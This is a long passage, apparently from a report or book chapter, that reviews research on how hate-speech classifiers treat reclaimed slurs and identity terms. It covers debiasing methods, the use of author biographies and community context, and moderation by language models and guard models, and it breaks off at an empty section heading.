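If most training posts containing "gay" are hateful, the obvious correction is to add harmless ones. Dixon, Li and colleagues proposed this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), before BERT appeared. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where identity terms were unevenly distributed between toxic and harmless comments. They measured the bias by putting identity terms into template sentences.

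The number of posts needed can be large. In the earlier toy example, 900 of 1,000 posts with a term were hateful. Adding 800 harmless posts would lower the hateful share to half. If only 10% of the posts without the term are hateful, it would take 8,000 added harmless posts in total to make the term uninformative. The source of the new posts also matters, because if they all came from an encyclopaedia, the classifier could learn that encyclopaedic prose is harmless and still flag the term in a tweet.

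*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag et al., 2022) tested the method on a model that Twitter used to keep abusive tweets out of recommendations. Part of the model's training data was a random sample of tweets weighted by views, and 2% of these were abusive. The rest were tweets that the existing model scored highly for abuse or that users were likely to report, and 30% of these were abusive. This second sample can create a feedback loop, because tweets containing a word the model already associates with abuse are more likely to enter the training data.

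The researchers trained a simple model to predict false alarms from the words in each tweet. The 350 most predictive words included "gay", "Muslim" and "queer", and also the n-word, the b-word and other insults that the researchers classed as reclaimed speech. The researchers then added about 46,000 random tweets containing such words to the roughly 515,000 in the training data.

Yee and colleagues' main measure was BPSN AUC, the probability that a random abusive tweet without a given word scores higher than a random harmless tweet with it. It rose for some words and fell for others, and they found nothing in the data that explained the difference. It did not improve for a group of potentially insulting terms for women.

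They consider the new model better because the gap in BPSN AUC between the best and worst words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. But the gap would also shrink if the best words' scores fell. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision, fell only slightly, from 0.657 to 0.645, and the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers may have added too few tweets. For each word, they added half as many tweets as there were harmless ones already, and about 18% of the new tweets were abusive. If a word appeared in 1,000 harmless and 500 abusive tweets, adding 410 harmless and 90 abusive ones would lower the abusive share only from 33% to 30%.

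The study used only tweets for testing, so it doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to another platform. The labels also don't separate reclaimed uses of a word from its other harmless uses.

### Collecting reclaimed uses

A random sample of posts containing a slur may include very few reclaimed uses, so developers may have to search for them. Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language*, built the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset to provide such examples and fine-tuned a classifier on it. *ReCLAIM Project* (Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first hate speech dataset devoted to reclaimed slurs. Training on reclaimed uses addresses the problem most directly, but the data also need enough attacks that use the same slurs, or the classifier could learn that the slurs are harmless.

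Cuccarini and colleagues looked for reclaimed uses in an existing Italian dataset on homophobia and transphobia. They selected 1,742 tweets containing words from a list of mostly derogatory terms. Three experts judged each use, and a majority considered only 168 reclaimed. The experts disagreed about 217 tweets, nearly a third of which contained the feminine form of the Italian f-slur. In other cases they couldn't tell whether the writer belonged to the group, and one slur also appeared as a nickname for Francesca.

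Some of the tweets they judged reclaimed were labeled "homotransphobic" in the original dataset. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag these tweets, and no change to the loss would correct the errors in the labels.

Cuccarini and colleagues gave four differently worded instructions to Qwen, a large language model, instead of training a classifier on the new labels. Qwen's best accuracy was 82%, while always answering "not reclaimed" would have scored 90%. Its macro-F1 was between 0.43 and 0.58, compared with 0.47 for that constant answer. Under the most successful instruction, Qwen judged whether the listed words were used to offend people, rather than whether they were reclaimed. A word in a quotation or a nickname can be neither offensive nor reclaimed, so some of the errors may come from the instruction.

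### Making phrases less predictive

Developers can also change how much each existing post counts. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, did this for two-word phrases that were strongly associated with one label. They gave each tweet a weight of 1 + α, where α is zero or more, and calculated for each phrase

weighted share of a label = total weight of tweets with the phrase and that label / total weight of tweets with the phrase

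Suppose a phrase occurs in eight racist tweets and two harmless ones. If each harmless tweet gets an α of 3, the two together count as eight, and the racist share falls from 80% to 50%. The procedure chooses the weights for all tweets at once to lower the largest share for each phrase, and it penalizes very large weights. The loss then uses these weights during fine-tuning.

The method needs no new posts and no list of terms, but it can make the classifier depend heavily on a few harmless examples. F1 fell from 91% to 86% on the Davidson tweets and from 81% to 78% on the collection labelled for racism and sexism. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the drop to test tweets that share the training tweets' associations between phrases and labels. They call the scores macro averages, but the error counts they publish for a related classifier fit only averages weighted by class size. The scores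 are therefore a poor guide to how much more hate the classifier missed.

They also applied the classifiers to tweets from another source, with 10,000 in African American English and 10,000 in English associated with white users. The table shows the average probability that the classifiers gave to each label, before and after reweighting:

| Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
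|---|---|---|
| Racist | 4.9% → 2.8% | 0.5% → 0.7% |
| Sexist | 16.2% → about 24% | 5.5% → 9.2% |
| Hateful | 5.8% → 4.3% | 2.6% → 3.1% |
| Offensive | 36% → 19% | 14% → 11% |

Mozafari and colleagues emphasise the ratio between the two groups, which fell for every label. For "sexist", however, it fell from 2.9 to 2.6 while the probabilities rose in both groups. The figure of 24% follows from the published ratio. Nobody had labelled these tweets for hate, so the smaller relative difference between dialects doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. The "-a" form of the n-word was about 30 times as common in the African American English tweets, so the test probably covers many in-group uses, but there are no separate results for them.

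### Spreading the model's attention

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to make BERT use more of the surrounding words, whatever the term. Their method measures how widely each token spreads its attention, using entropy:

H = −sum of a × ln(a)

Here a is the share of attention that the token gives to each token in the post, including itself. In a post of four tokens, equal shares of 25% give an H of 1.39. A token that gives 91% to itself and 3% to each of the others has an H of only 0.40. Training then rewards high entropy:

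total loss = ordinary loss − α × sum over the layers of the average H

The constant α sets the strength of the reward, which is meant to make the vector for "woman" in "As a Muslim woman, I agree" carry more information from "I agree". Wider attention makes this possible but doesn't ensure that the last layer uses the information correctly.

Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three datasets and tested it on template sentences, half of them hateful, that contain neutral identity terms. They report subgroup AUC, which measures how well the model separates hateful from harmless sentences containing the same term, with 0.5 being chance. The shares of sentences flagged are estimates from the published F1 scores, and they could be fairly inaccurate if those scores are averages of runs with very different results.

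| Training tweets | Subgroup AUC | Hateful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, misogyny | 0.71 → 0.80 | 75% → 86% | 56% → 57% |
| Italian, misogyny | 0.47 → 0.49 | 83% → 86% | 88% → 88% |
| English, various targets | 0.69 → 0.74 | 31% → 98% | 26% → 93% |

With the English misogyny data, the classifier became clearly better at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones with the same term. It caught more hateful sentences, but the number of false alarms did not change. Raising the threshold for flagging a sentence could trade some of that gain for fewer false alarms. In the third dataset, 88% of the training tweets were hateful, and the corrected classifier flagged nearly every template. The Italian classifier was no better than chance before or after the correction.

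On ordinary test tweets about misogyny, F1 for the hateful class rose by about one point or less in both languages. The method also avoids the importance penalty's reliance on a complete list of terms. With a full list, the penalty raised subgroup AUC on the English misogyny templates from ordinary BERT's 0.71 to 0.78, but with terms missing, AUC was only 0.69. None of these tests included reclaimed slurs.

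### Deciding first how the word is used

Another approach is to tell the classifier explicitly whether the word is pejorative in context. In *PejorativITy*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) studied 24 Italian words that can be neutral or used to insult women, such as "balena", which means "whale" but can also refer to a fat woman. They collected 50 tweets for each word and fine-tuned an Italian BERT to predict whether the word was pejorative in each tweet, achieving a macro-F1 of 0.82.

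A second classifier then checked each tweet for misogyny, using the first one's prediction. The researchers either added the prediction to the end of the tweet or replaced the ambiguous word with a clear one, such as "cetaceo" (cetacean) or "grassa" (fat). Macro-F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.75 with the added prediction and to 0.77 with the replacement. With human labels instead of the first classifier's predictions, the scores were 0.83 and 0.87, so more accurate predictions about the word would help further.

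Muti and colleagues count 25 false alarms among the 68 harmless test tweets before the change, 16 with the note and 21 with the replacement. Their F1 scores, averaged over three runs, instead correspond to about 17, 18 and 15 false alarms, while the number of misogynous tweets found rose from about 17 to 23 of 28. The method clearly helped on these tweets, but perhaps by finding more misogyny rather than by raising fewer false alarms.

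The gain mostly disappeared on two older collections of Italian tweets, where the researchers retrained the misogyny classifier but kept the same word classifier. Adding the note raised macro-F1 by three or four points on tweets containing the listed words, but only 34 of 1,000 test tweets in one collection and 192 of 1,000 in the other contained them. Across all the tweets, macro-F1 rose by a point at most, and false alarms stayed at 107 in one collection and fell from 127 to 126 in the other. Replacing the words didn't improve macro-F1 in either collection, and false alarms rose from 107 to 112 in one and fell from 127 to 121 in the other.

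The study did not test reclaimed slurs. They would probably be harder, because the first classifier would need to detect the speaker's attitude, which BERT's word vectors captured poorly in HateWiC. The note failed most often on tweets that reported a misogynistic remark to condemn it, where the word is pejorative but the tweet isn't misogynous.

### Keeping up with new slang

A classifier may also have to label slurs that came into use after developers collected its training data. Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Youth language and emerging slurs*, addressed this problem for young people's language. They built three test sets, one for emerging hate terms, one for established terms and one to check for overfitting. They compared four existing classifiers and then fine-tuned a new one for the language young people use.

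They considered slurs only in hateful speech, so their work concerns hate that a classifier misses because it doesn't know a word. Teaching it the word from hateful examples alone could lead it to treat the word itself as a sign of hate, causing false alarms when friends use the term among themselves. A fourth test set, with harmless uses of the new terms, would show whether this happens.

### Does debiasing just lower every score?

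Debiasing is any attempt to make a classifier depend less on misleading cues. A serious objection is that it may make a word count for less whether or not the use is hateful, so the classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

Suppose two hateful posts with "queer" score 0.90 and 0.70, and two harmless ones score 0.80 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all four. If a correction lowers every score by 0.25, the classifier flags only one hateful and one harmless post, which halves both the false positive rate and recall. BPSN AUC could improve, since harmless posts with "queer" now score lower. Subgroup AUC stays at 0.75 because the order of the four posts hasn't changed.

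*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for the objection. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned and tested RoBERTa on about 86,000 tweets from the Founta collection. They measured each correction's effect separately on neutral identity terms, slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups (including reclaimed ones), and swear words. In debiased training, RoBERTa learned alongside a simple model that saw only listed words, much as BERT did in Ravuru and Srivastava's later experiment. Another correction kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa. The last three columns show how many harmless tweets each version flagged.

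| Training | F1, all tweets | Neutral identity terms | Slurs | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 10.2% | 12 of 14 | 64.7% |
| Debiased for swear words | 85.6% | 14.0% | 12 of 14 | 43.7% |
| Debiased for all three lists | 86.9% | 11.2% | 10 of 14 | 44.6% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 92.6% | 6.3% | 12 of 14 | 62.0% |

The study's percentages for slurs fit a test with only 14 harmless tweets, so the apparent improvement in the false alarm rate from 86% to 71% is a difference of two tweets. Training on the hardest third reduced false alarms for neutral identity terms without lowering F1, but did not reduce them for slurs.

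Debiased training reduced false alarms on tweets with swear words, but with all three lists, F1 on those tweets fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. An F1 of 97.3% is possible only if at most about 250 of the 3,236 tweets with swear words in the test were harmless. The correction therefore prevented at most about 50 false alarms, while the fall in F1 implies that the classifier missed roughly 400 more toxic tweets.

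Some of those 400 missed tweets may not have been toxic. Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in the test tweets, and a classifier that stops copying annotators' dislike of swearing will score worse against the annotators' labels. Mozafari and colleagues explain their lower scores in a similar way. This is a fair defence, but to learn how many of the missed tweets were mislabelled, someone would have to read them, ideally without knowing which classifier had flagged them.

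Results on other data answer the objection better. Zhou and colleagues also tested classifiers on 3,000 sentences written to include toxic remarks with almost no swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". All the classifiers did poorly, but debiased training improved F1, so it had done more than make RoBERTa ignore swear words. The rise in subgroup AUC with wider attention is also evidence against a uniform reduction, at least for neutral terms in English templates. Kennedy and colleagues' importance penalty reduced false alarms while maintaining recall on Gab. None of these studies reports a comparable result for reclaimed slurs.

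Zhou and colleagues favour correcting the labels. In a trial, they had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that had been labelled toxic. Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 changes and agreed with 84% of them.

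Retraining on the new labels cut the false positive rate for the dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%, more than any other correction the researchers tried, and F1 fell by less than a point. On tweets from another source, where users had stated their race, the share flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for African American users and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white users. Those tweets had no toxicity labels, so the classifier may also have missed more abuse. In one example, the rewriting changed the "-a" form of the n-word to "guy", which removes the word whose use the classifier needs to learn. The researchers warn against using the method in practice and recommend labels from speakers of the dialect instead.

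### What to measure before and after

Anyone choosing among these methods should measure, for each slur or identity term, the share of hateful posts and the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. The harmless posts should include self-descriptions, reclaimed uses and mentions, counted separately because a method may help with one and not the others. With 400 harmless posts for a term, the standard error of the share flagged is at most 2.5 percentage points.

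Subgroup AUC shows whether the classifier has become better at separating hateful from harmless posts that contain the same term. BPSN AUC and the false positive rate can't show this alone, because both can improve when the scores of all posts with the term fall. The shares of posts flagged are still necessary because a platform acts on labels, and a better ranking doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms at the platform's threshold.

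Developers can compare the retrained classifier with the simplest correction, which is to keep the old classifier and raise its threshold for posts containing the term. They can set that threshold so that the old classifier finds as many hateful posts as the new one. If the new one doesn't then flag fewer harmless posts, retraining has done no more for that term than raising the threshold would.

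At least one test set should come from a different source than the training posts and be labeled by people who know how the group uses the word. Dorn and colleagues' templates work for LGBTQ+ slurs, but developers should remember that the original tweets were ones Detoxify had rated as toxic. The test should also include terms that the correction didn't target, since debiasing for swear words raised false alarms on neutral identity terms from 10.2% to 14.0%. Developers should repeat the training with several random seeds, both before and after the change.

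## Telling the classifier who is speaking

When the right label depends on who wrote a post, the direct remedy is to give the classifier information about the author. Developers can add the author's profile to the post, train a separate model to represent authors, or include the community where the post appeared. Community names have helped the most so far, while profile biographies have mostly made little difference or lowered scores.

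### What a community's name reveals

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and habits. A comment that ends "the [t-slur] is dying on me lol" comes from the subreddit for Honda cars, where the word means a transmission. In the hostile subreddit CringeAnarchy, the same word is usually an insult. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) tested whether BERT could use a comment's subreddit to tell these uses apart. They fine-tuned it on their earlier collection of about 40,000 comments to separate derogatory uses of three slurs from all other uses.

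One version of BERT received the subreddit's name directly before the comment. Another received it after the comment, behind a separator token that marks the two as distinct pieces of text. A third version also received the names of the five most similar subreddits. To find these, the researchers counted how many active users each pair of subreddits had in common, across about 10,400 subreddits. The program GloVe turned the counts into a list of 150 numbers for each subreddit, so that subreddits with many of the same users got similar lists. For example, the closest neighbours of "gaybros" were "askgaybros", "gay" and "gaymers".

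The table shows the share of comments that each version flagged as derogatory:

| Information given to BERT | Derogatory | Reclaimed | Mentions and similar uses | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 88.1% | 47.2% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Name in front of the comment | 88.1% | 42.3% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| Name after a separator | 88.1% | 39.6% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Name and five similar subreddits | 87.8% | 39.8% | 8.8% | 4.8% |

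When given the name after a separator, BERT flagged 219 of the 553 reclaimed comments, down from 261, and it found as many derogatory comments as before. One of the comments it no longer flagged began "[t-slur] here, some of us are actually really cool". The improvement probably isn't due to chance in which comments were in the dataset, but BERT still flagged two in five reclaimed comments. Almost all the reclaimed comments contain the f-slur or the t-slur, so the result provides little evidence about the n-word.

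Kurrek and colleagues emphasise that giving BERT the subreddit's name corrected 1,364 of its errors. It also introduced 1,067 new ones, so the net gain was 297 comments out of nearly 40,000. The new errors included 587 derogatory comments that BERT had caught without the name. With the name, BERT caught 599 others that it had missed before, so the share of derogatory comments it caught stayed at 88%.

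The subreddit's name may partly act as another shortcut. If most training comments from a subreddit are derogatory, fine-tuning can teach BERT to raise the score of every comment posted there, including those that object to a slur. Similarly, the name of a supportive subreddit can lower the score of a real attack. Error rates for each subreddit would show how often this happened.

The researchers also spread each subreddit's comments across the training and test data, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar community. The names of similar subreddits should help most with an unfamiliar community, but they made almost no difference in this test, perhaps because 8% of the subreddits supplied 80% of the comments.

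### Adding biographies to MultiPRIDE

Twitter is less clearly divided into communities than Reddit, but its users can describe themselves in a short biography. In MultiPRIDE's second task, teams could use these biographies along with the Italian and Spanish posts. According to Ciminelli and colleagues, about 8% of the Italian training posts and 6% of the Spanish ones had no biography. Ferrando and colleagues expected the biographies to help considerably, because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing. Information about authors had also greatly improved results in an earlier Italian competition on identifying the stance of tweets.

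Most teams joined the post and the biography into one text and fine-tuned a model as before. Traina and colleagues put a separator token and the Italian word for "context" between them. Visconti and Manzi marked the start of the biography with "BIO". The organisers' BERT baseline added one learned vector to every token of the post and a different one to every token of the biography, so that the model could distinguish them.

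The organisers could compare 24 runs, including their own baselines, with and without biographies. With biographies added, macro-F1 fell in 15 runs and rose in nine. The median change was a loss of about 0.006, the largest gain was 0.034, and the largest loss was 0.155. The three runs that gained most had all scored below the baseline on text alone, so some of them may simply have had more room to improve.

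Mercurio, Talluto and colleagues (2026) had the best Italian score with biographies. They had also translated reclaimed posts from English and Spanish into Italian to get more training examples. At the other end was the multilingual classifier in *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE* (Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică, 2026), which had the largest loss in each language. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the runs:

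| Run | Italian, text only | Italian, with biography | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT baseline | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| Mercurio and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.902 | – | – |
| Traina and colleagues, one model per language | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Crescenzi and colleagues, logistic regression | 0.896 | 0.883 | – | – |
| Visconti and Manzi | 0.890 | 0.816 | – | – |
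| Le Pollotec and colleagues | 0.854 | 0.740 | 0.648 | 0.493 |

The Italian baseline's gain of 0.025 looks like the best evidence for biographies, since the organisers changed little else. With biographies, the baseline found 110 of the 139 reclaimed posts instead of 95, but wrongly labelled 15 other posts as reclaimed instead of seven. However, the organisers trained each baseline only once, and in another team's tests a similar Italian classifier's score varied by about as much between random seeds. The baseline's published figures also match those of the winning Italian entry without biographies to the last digit, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

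In Spanish, the baseline found three fewer reclaimed posts when biographies were added, and wrongly labelled 100 other posts instead of 104. Without them, it had made far more mistakes than the Italian baseline, so there were many that biographies could have corrected.

### Why the biographies rarely helped

Several teams blame irrelevant content. Le Pollotec and colleagues found that many biographies were generic, with phrases such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Crescenzi and colleagues mention hashtags, quotations and political statements that have nothing to do with reclamation. Such material also gives a classifier more words that happen to occur in only one class.

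Visconti and Manzi suggest that simply attaching the biography adds noise. The organisers summarise this explanation as dilution, meaning that the biography weakens the signals in the post. This is plausible for Italian, where reclaimed posts average 127 characters and a Twitter biography can have up to 160. It also fits the errors. With biographies, Visconti and Manzi's classifier labelled fewer posts as reclaimed, correctly finding 75 instead of 103 and wrongly labelling four others as reclaimed instead of ten. Adding a biography may also have obscured the post's length, a useful cue in Italian.

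Irrelevant content is a less convincing explanation for the largest loss. In Spanish, Le Pollotec and colleagues' classifier found 64 of the 88 reclaimed posts from the text alone. With biographies added, it labelled only four posts as reclaimed, three of them correctly. Random noise should cause errors in both directions, but this classifier rarely used one of its two labels. It had been trained for only two passes through the data. After its first pass, Ciminelli and colleagues' classifier scored no better than always answering "not reclaimed", so the Spanish classifier may have needed more training to learn from the longer input. In Italian, adding biographies instead increased the number of posts wrongly labelled as reclaimed from 37 to 96.

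Some models couldn't process parts of the biographies properly. One team, Kenji-Endo, trained a small language model from scratch on text that lacked emojis. Ferrando and colleagues report that 34% of the biographies contained at least one symbol that this model had to break into raw bytes, compared with 10% of the posts. Such a model might fail to recognize a rainbow flag, which could be the only sign in a biography that its author is LGBTQ+.

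Traina and colleagues propose that biographies help when they fit the post, and that this happens more often in Italian than in Spanish, but they didn't measure how well each biography fitted its post. With biographies, their Italian model improved by 0.015, while their multilingual model got slightly worse in Italian and lost 0.065 in Spanish. They also chose the training settings separately for each task, so the biographies aren't the only difference.

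Even for a simple classifier, whether biographies helped depended on the test. When Crescenzi and colleagues tested logistic regression by repeatedly splitting their training posts, adding biographies raised macro-F1 from 0.885 to 0.904. But biographies lowered it from 0.957 to 0.902 on 218 held-out posts, and by 0.013 on the official test.

To test whether a trained classifier uses the biographies, researchers could pair each test post with the biography of another author chosen at random and run the classifier again. If the score stayed the same, the classifier would be either not using the biographies or not benefiting from them. If the score fell, the correct biographies must have contained useful information, even if training with them had made the classifier worse at interpreting the posts themselves.

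### A separate model of the author

When a team joins the two texts, the classifier has to learn on its own that a biography matters because it may reveal who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to teach this directly by using two BERT-type models, one trained to recognise reclaimed uses and the other to recognise authors who belong to the LGBTQ+ community.

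Tedeschini and Fasulo had no reliable information about the users' identities, so they used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to guess. Given each post and the user's biography, the model output 1 if the user seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community and 0 if not. They instructed it to consider writing style as well as content. It output 1 for 430 of the 1,086 Italian training posts (40%) and 362 of the 876 Spanish ones (41%). They could not check these guesses with the users themselves.

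They then fine-tuned the author model to reproduce DeepSeek's guesses from the same posts and biographies. Its output matched DeepSeek's on 75% of the Italian examples and 79% of the Spanish ones. Always answering 0 would have matched about 60% and 59%. The author model read the posts too because biographies alone had given worse results in early trials. Its output therefore approximates DeepSeek's guess based on a post and its author's profile, and is not a purely separate source of information.

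The text model and the author model each turn the post and biography into a vector. A gate, which is a small network, decides how much of each vector to keep. If t is the text model's vector and u is the author model's vector, the gate computes

g = σ(W₂ × tanh(W₁ × [t, u]))

combined vector = g × t + (1 − g) × u

Here [t, u] is the vectors t and u placed end to end, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. tanh keeps numbers between −1 and 1, and σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. The gate g has a separate value for each position in the vectors. If t is 0.5 at some position, u is −1.0 and g is 0.8, the combined value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.2. A final layer uses the combined vector to predict whether the post reclaims the term.

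Tedeschini and Fasulo first trained only the gate and the last layer, then the whole system at a lower learning rate. Keeping the author model fixed gave worse results. But training the author model on the reclamation labels too can make it represent group membership less well, so that the system becomes more like two copies of the same classifier with different starting weights.

The system did no better than joining the two texts. The table compares it with Tedeschini and Fasulo's BERT-type baseline on development posts and with the organisers' baseline on the official test. All of these classifiers had the biographies as input. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random seeds.

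| Macro-F1 | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Own baseline, development posts | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| AIWizards, development posts | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.02 |
| Organisers' baseline, official test | 0.898 | 0.697 |
| AIWizards, official test | 0.855 | 0.695 |

Tedeschini and Fasulo call the development scores statistically equivalent because the differences aren't significant. With five runs each, that shows only that chance could explain the differences. They also describe the test results as comparable to the baseline, which is fair for Spanish but not for Italian. In Italian, their system found 97 reclaimed posts and wrongly labelled 19 others as reclaimed, while the organisers' baseline found 110 and wrongly labelled 15. The organisers used a different pretrained model, though, so the gate and the author model may not account for the whole gap.

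In one of its serious errors, the system labelled as reclaimed an Italian tweet that called a group of people a rainbow rabble of [f-slur]s and lesbians and hoped the coronavirus would clean them up. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signals about the author may have outweighed the plainly hostile text, or that the training data contained too few hateful examples of certain slurs. Publishing the gate's values for the misclassified posts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

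DeepSeek's guesses also suggest that group membership alone can't determine the label. Even if every reclaimed post came from an author whom DeepSeek considered a member, only 207 (48%) of those authors' 430 Italian posts would be reclaimed. In Spanish, the share would be 37%. Members also write neutral posts, quote insults and reject slurs. Visconti and Manzi give the example of a man who writes that he is proud to be gay but takes offence when people call him the f-slur. Their classifier labelled the post as reclaimed.

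Biographies also don't always show whether the writer belongs to the group a slur targets. In one Spanish post that reclaims a slur, the writer said he had woken up more of a [slur for a gay man] than ever. In his biography, he says only that he is an architect in Popayán, Colombia.

### Should a classifier use identity at all?

Even with better results, platforms might not be justified in using such systems. Information about people's sexual orientation, ethnicity or religion is sensitive because others can use it to discriminate against, blackmail or prosecute them. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religious beliefs, or that concern sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers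 information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of someone's partner. A platform that guessed its users' orientation from their posts would therefore need to meet one of the exceptions, such as by getting their explicit consent.

Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping. They say that their labels capture signs of affiliation or solidarity and aren't meant to infer a protected attribute. But their instructions ask DeepSeek to decide whether the user belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, which is inferring a protected attribute. On the project's website, they add that they don't endorse using the author model to identify or expose anyone, but someone else could still build the same model for that purpose.

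Wrong guesses can also do harm. Suppose 5% of 10,000 users are LGBTQ+, and a model correctly classifies 80% of LGBTQ+ users and the same share of other users. It would label 2,300 people as LGBTQ+, but only 400 of them (17%) would be. A leaked list could endanger all 2,300 in a country that punishes homosexuality. Visconti and Manzi decided against predicting membership partly because, without true labels, the predictions could add bias and subjectivity.

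A more modest approach would use only what users choose to say publicly about themselves, such as "queer writer" in a biography. The platform wouldn't have to guess anyone's identity or store a label for each user. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a man's public remark about being gay didn't entitle Facebook to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. Reading an explicit statement in a biography is therefore easier to defend than combining it with clues from elsewhere. Still, people write biographies to introduce themselves and may not expect a moderation system to use them.

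Users can lie about their identity, though. A hostile user who learns that "proud gay man" makes a platform more lenient can add it to his biography. Kurrek and colleagues point to a similar problem with age, which people have a reason to lie about if they want to see adult content. The users in MultiPRIDE wrote their biographies before anyone used them to judge slurs, so even a large improvement on that data wouldn't show how well the method would work once users knew about it. A platform could give less weight to recently edited biographies, but an abuser could edit his and wait before posting slurs.

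Real members of a group can also be abusive, and the QueerReclaimLex annotators judged some posts harmful even if a member wrote them. Membership also depends on the slur. A gay man who uses the t-slur against a trans woman isn't a member of the group it targets, but a classifier that only checks for signs that the writer is LGBTQ+ would treat him as one.

These objections are strongest against a rule that exempts members. A classifier can instead treat a biography as weak evidence. Let s again be the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", and suppose that a relevant biography lowers s by 1. An ambiguous post with an s of 0.5 would fall to −0.5, which lowers its probability of hate from 62% to 38%, so the classifier would no longer flag it. A clear attack with an s of 3 would fall to 2, but its probability of hate would still be 88%, so the classifier would still flag it. Limiting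 the effect of a biography also limits what an abuser can gain from a false claim, but the gate in the AIWizards system has no such limit.

Giving the classifier the community's name avoids some of these problems, because it can apply what it has learned about a forum to every comment there without examining the author. Posting in a forum for gay men can still reveal something about a person, but the platform already needs to know where a comment belongs to display it. An abuser can also post in a supportive forum, though its moderators may notice, whereas no one has to check a user's biography.

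A rule based on published identity also leaves out people who don't publish theirs. Someone who isn't out to family or an employer may have good reason to keep "queer" out of a public profile while using the word with friends online. If the classifier is more lenient towards people who disclose their identity, it puts pressure on others to disclose theirs or lose their posts. A platform that uses biographies should therefore also compare false positive rates for group members who state their identity publicly and those who don't. It could ask volunteers to state their identity confidentially for the test, so that it doesn't have to guess who belongs to the group.

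## Using a large language model instead

A fine-tuned BERT classifier learns what counts as hateful from labelled posts, so developers who want it to stop flagging reclaimed slurs have to collect new examples and retrain it. This change is much easier with a large language model, because they can write the exception into its instructions. But the model still has to judge from a short post whether the exception applies.

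### Policies written in words

A large language model predicts the next token of a text from all the tokens before it. To moderate a post, a platform gives the model a prompt with a policy, the post and a question, and treats the model's continuation as the verdict. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used with GPT-5.1. The prompt defines hate speech and lists common forms of it, with slurs as an example of derogation. The model has to answer 1 (hate) or 0 (non-hate), and should answer 0 if a post doesn't target an identity group. The prompt doesn't mention reclaimed slurs or quotation, but a developer could add a sentence about them in a minute.

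Developers train guard models specifically to judge whether a post violates a policy. Some, such as WildGuard, learn a fixed policy during training. Others, such as Google's ShieldGemma, receive the policy in the prompt. ShieldGemma scores "Yes" and "No" as possible next tokens, then converts the two scores into a probability with the same formula as BERT's last layer. Unlike BERT's scores, these depend on the wording of the policy as well as on the post. Like BERT, a guard model learns from labelled examples, so it could also learn to treat a slur as sufficient evidence of a violation.

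Several newer guard models are designed to apply policies that their operators write. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) includes two of them, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and DynaGuard, which receive a policy or a numbered list of rules along with each text. Operators of *SingGuard* (2026) can replace its default policy with their own. The model in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial", for text that might be harmful in some contexts. A platform could send these posts to human moderators, which would suit many posts containing reclaimed slurs.

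### The end of Perspective

Many sites will soon need a replacement for Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective, says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it wants to work on other problems. It doesn't mention errors on slurs or identity terms as a reason. It will not directly help users move to another system.

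Perspective was free, and Jigsaw (2021) reported in a press release that it received 500 million requests a day. On the support forum of Discourse, a forum software company, staff and users now point people who relied on Perspective to a feature that sorts posts with a language model. Researchers also used Perspective for measurement, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for them from its withdrawal in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

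Perspective still flags harmless self-descriptions. When Becker and colleagues retested it on texts written by language models, it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including "I'm glad I'm gay". Its precision for this group was about 15%. Of the other detectors they tested, only one, a BERT classifier, didn't have the same problem.

### Nine systems and 300 posts

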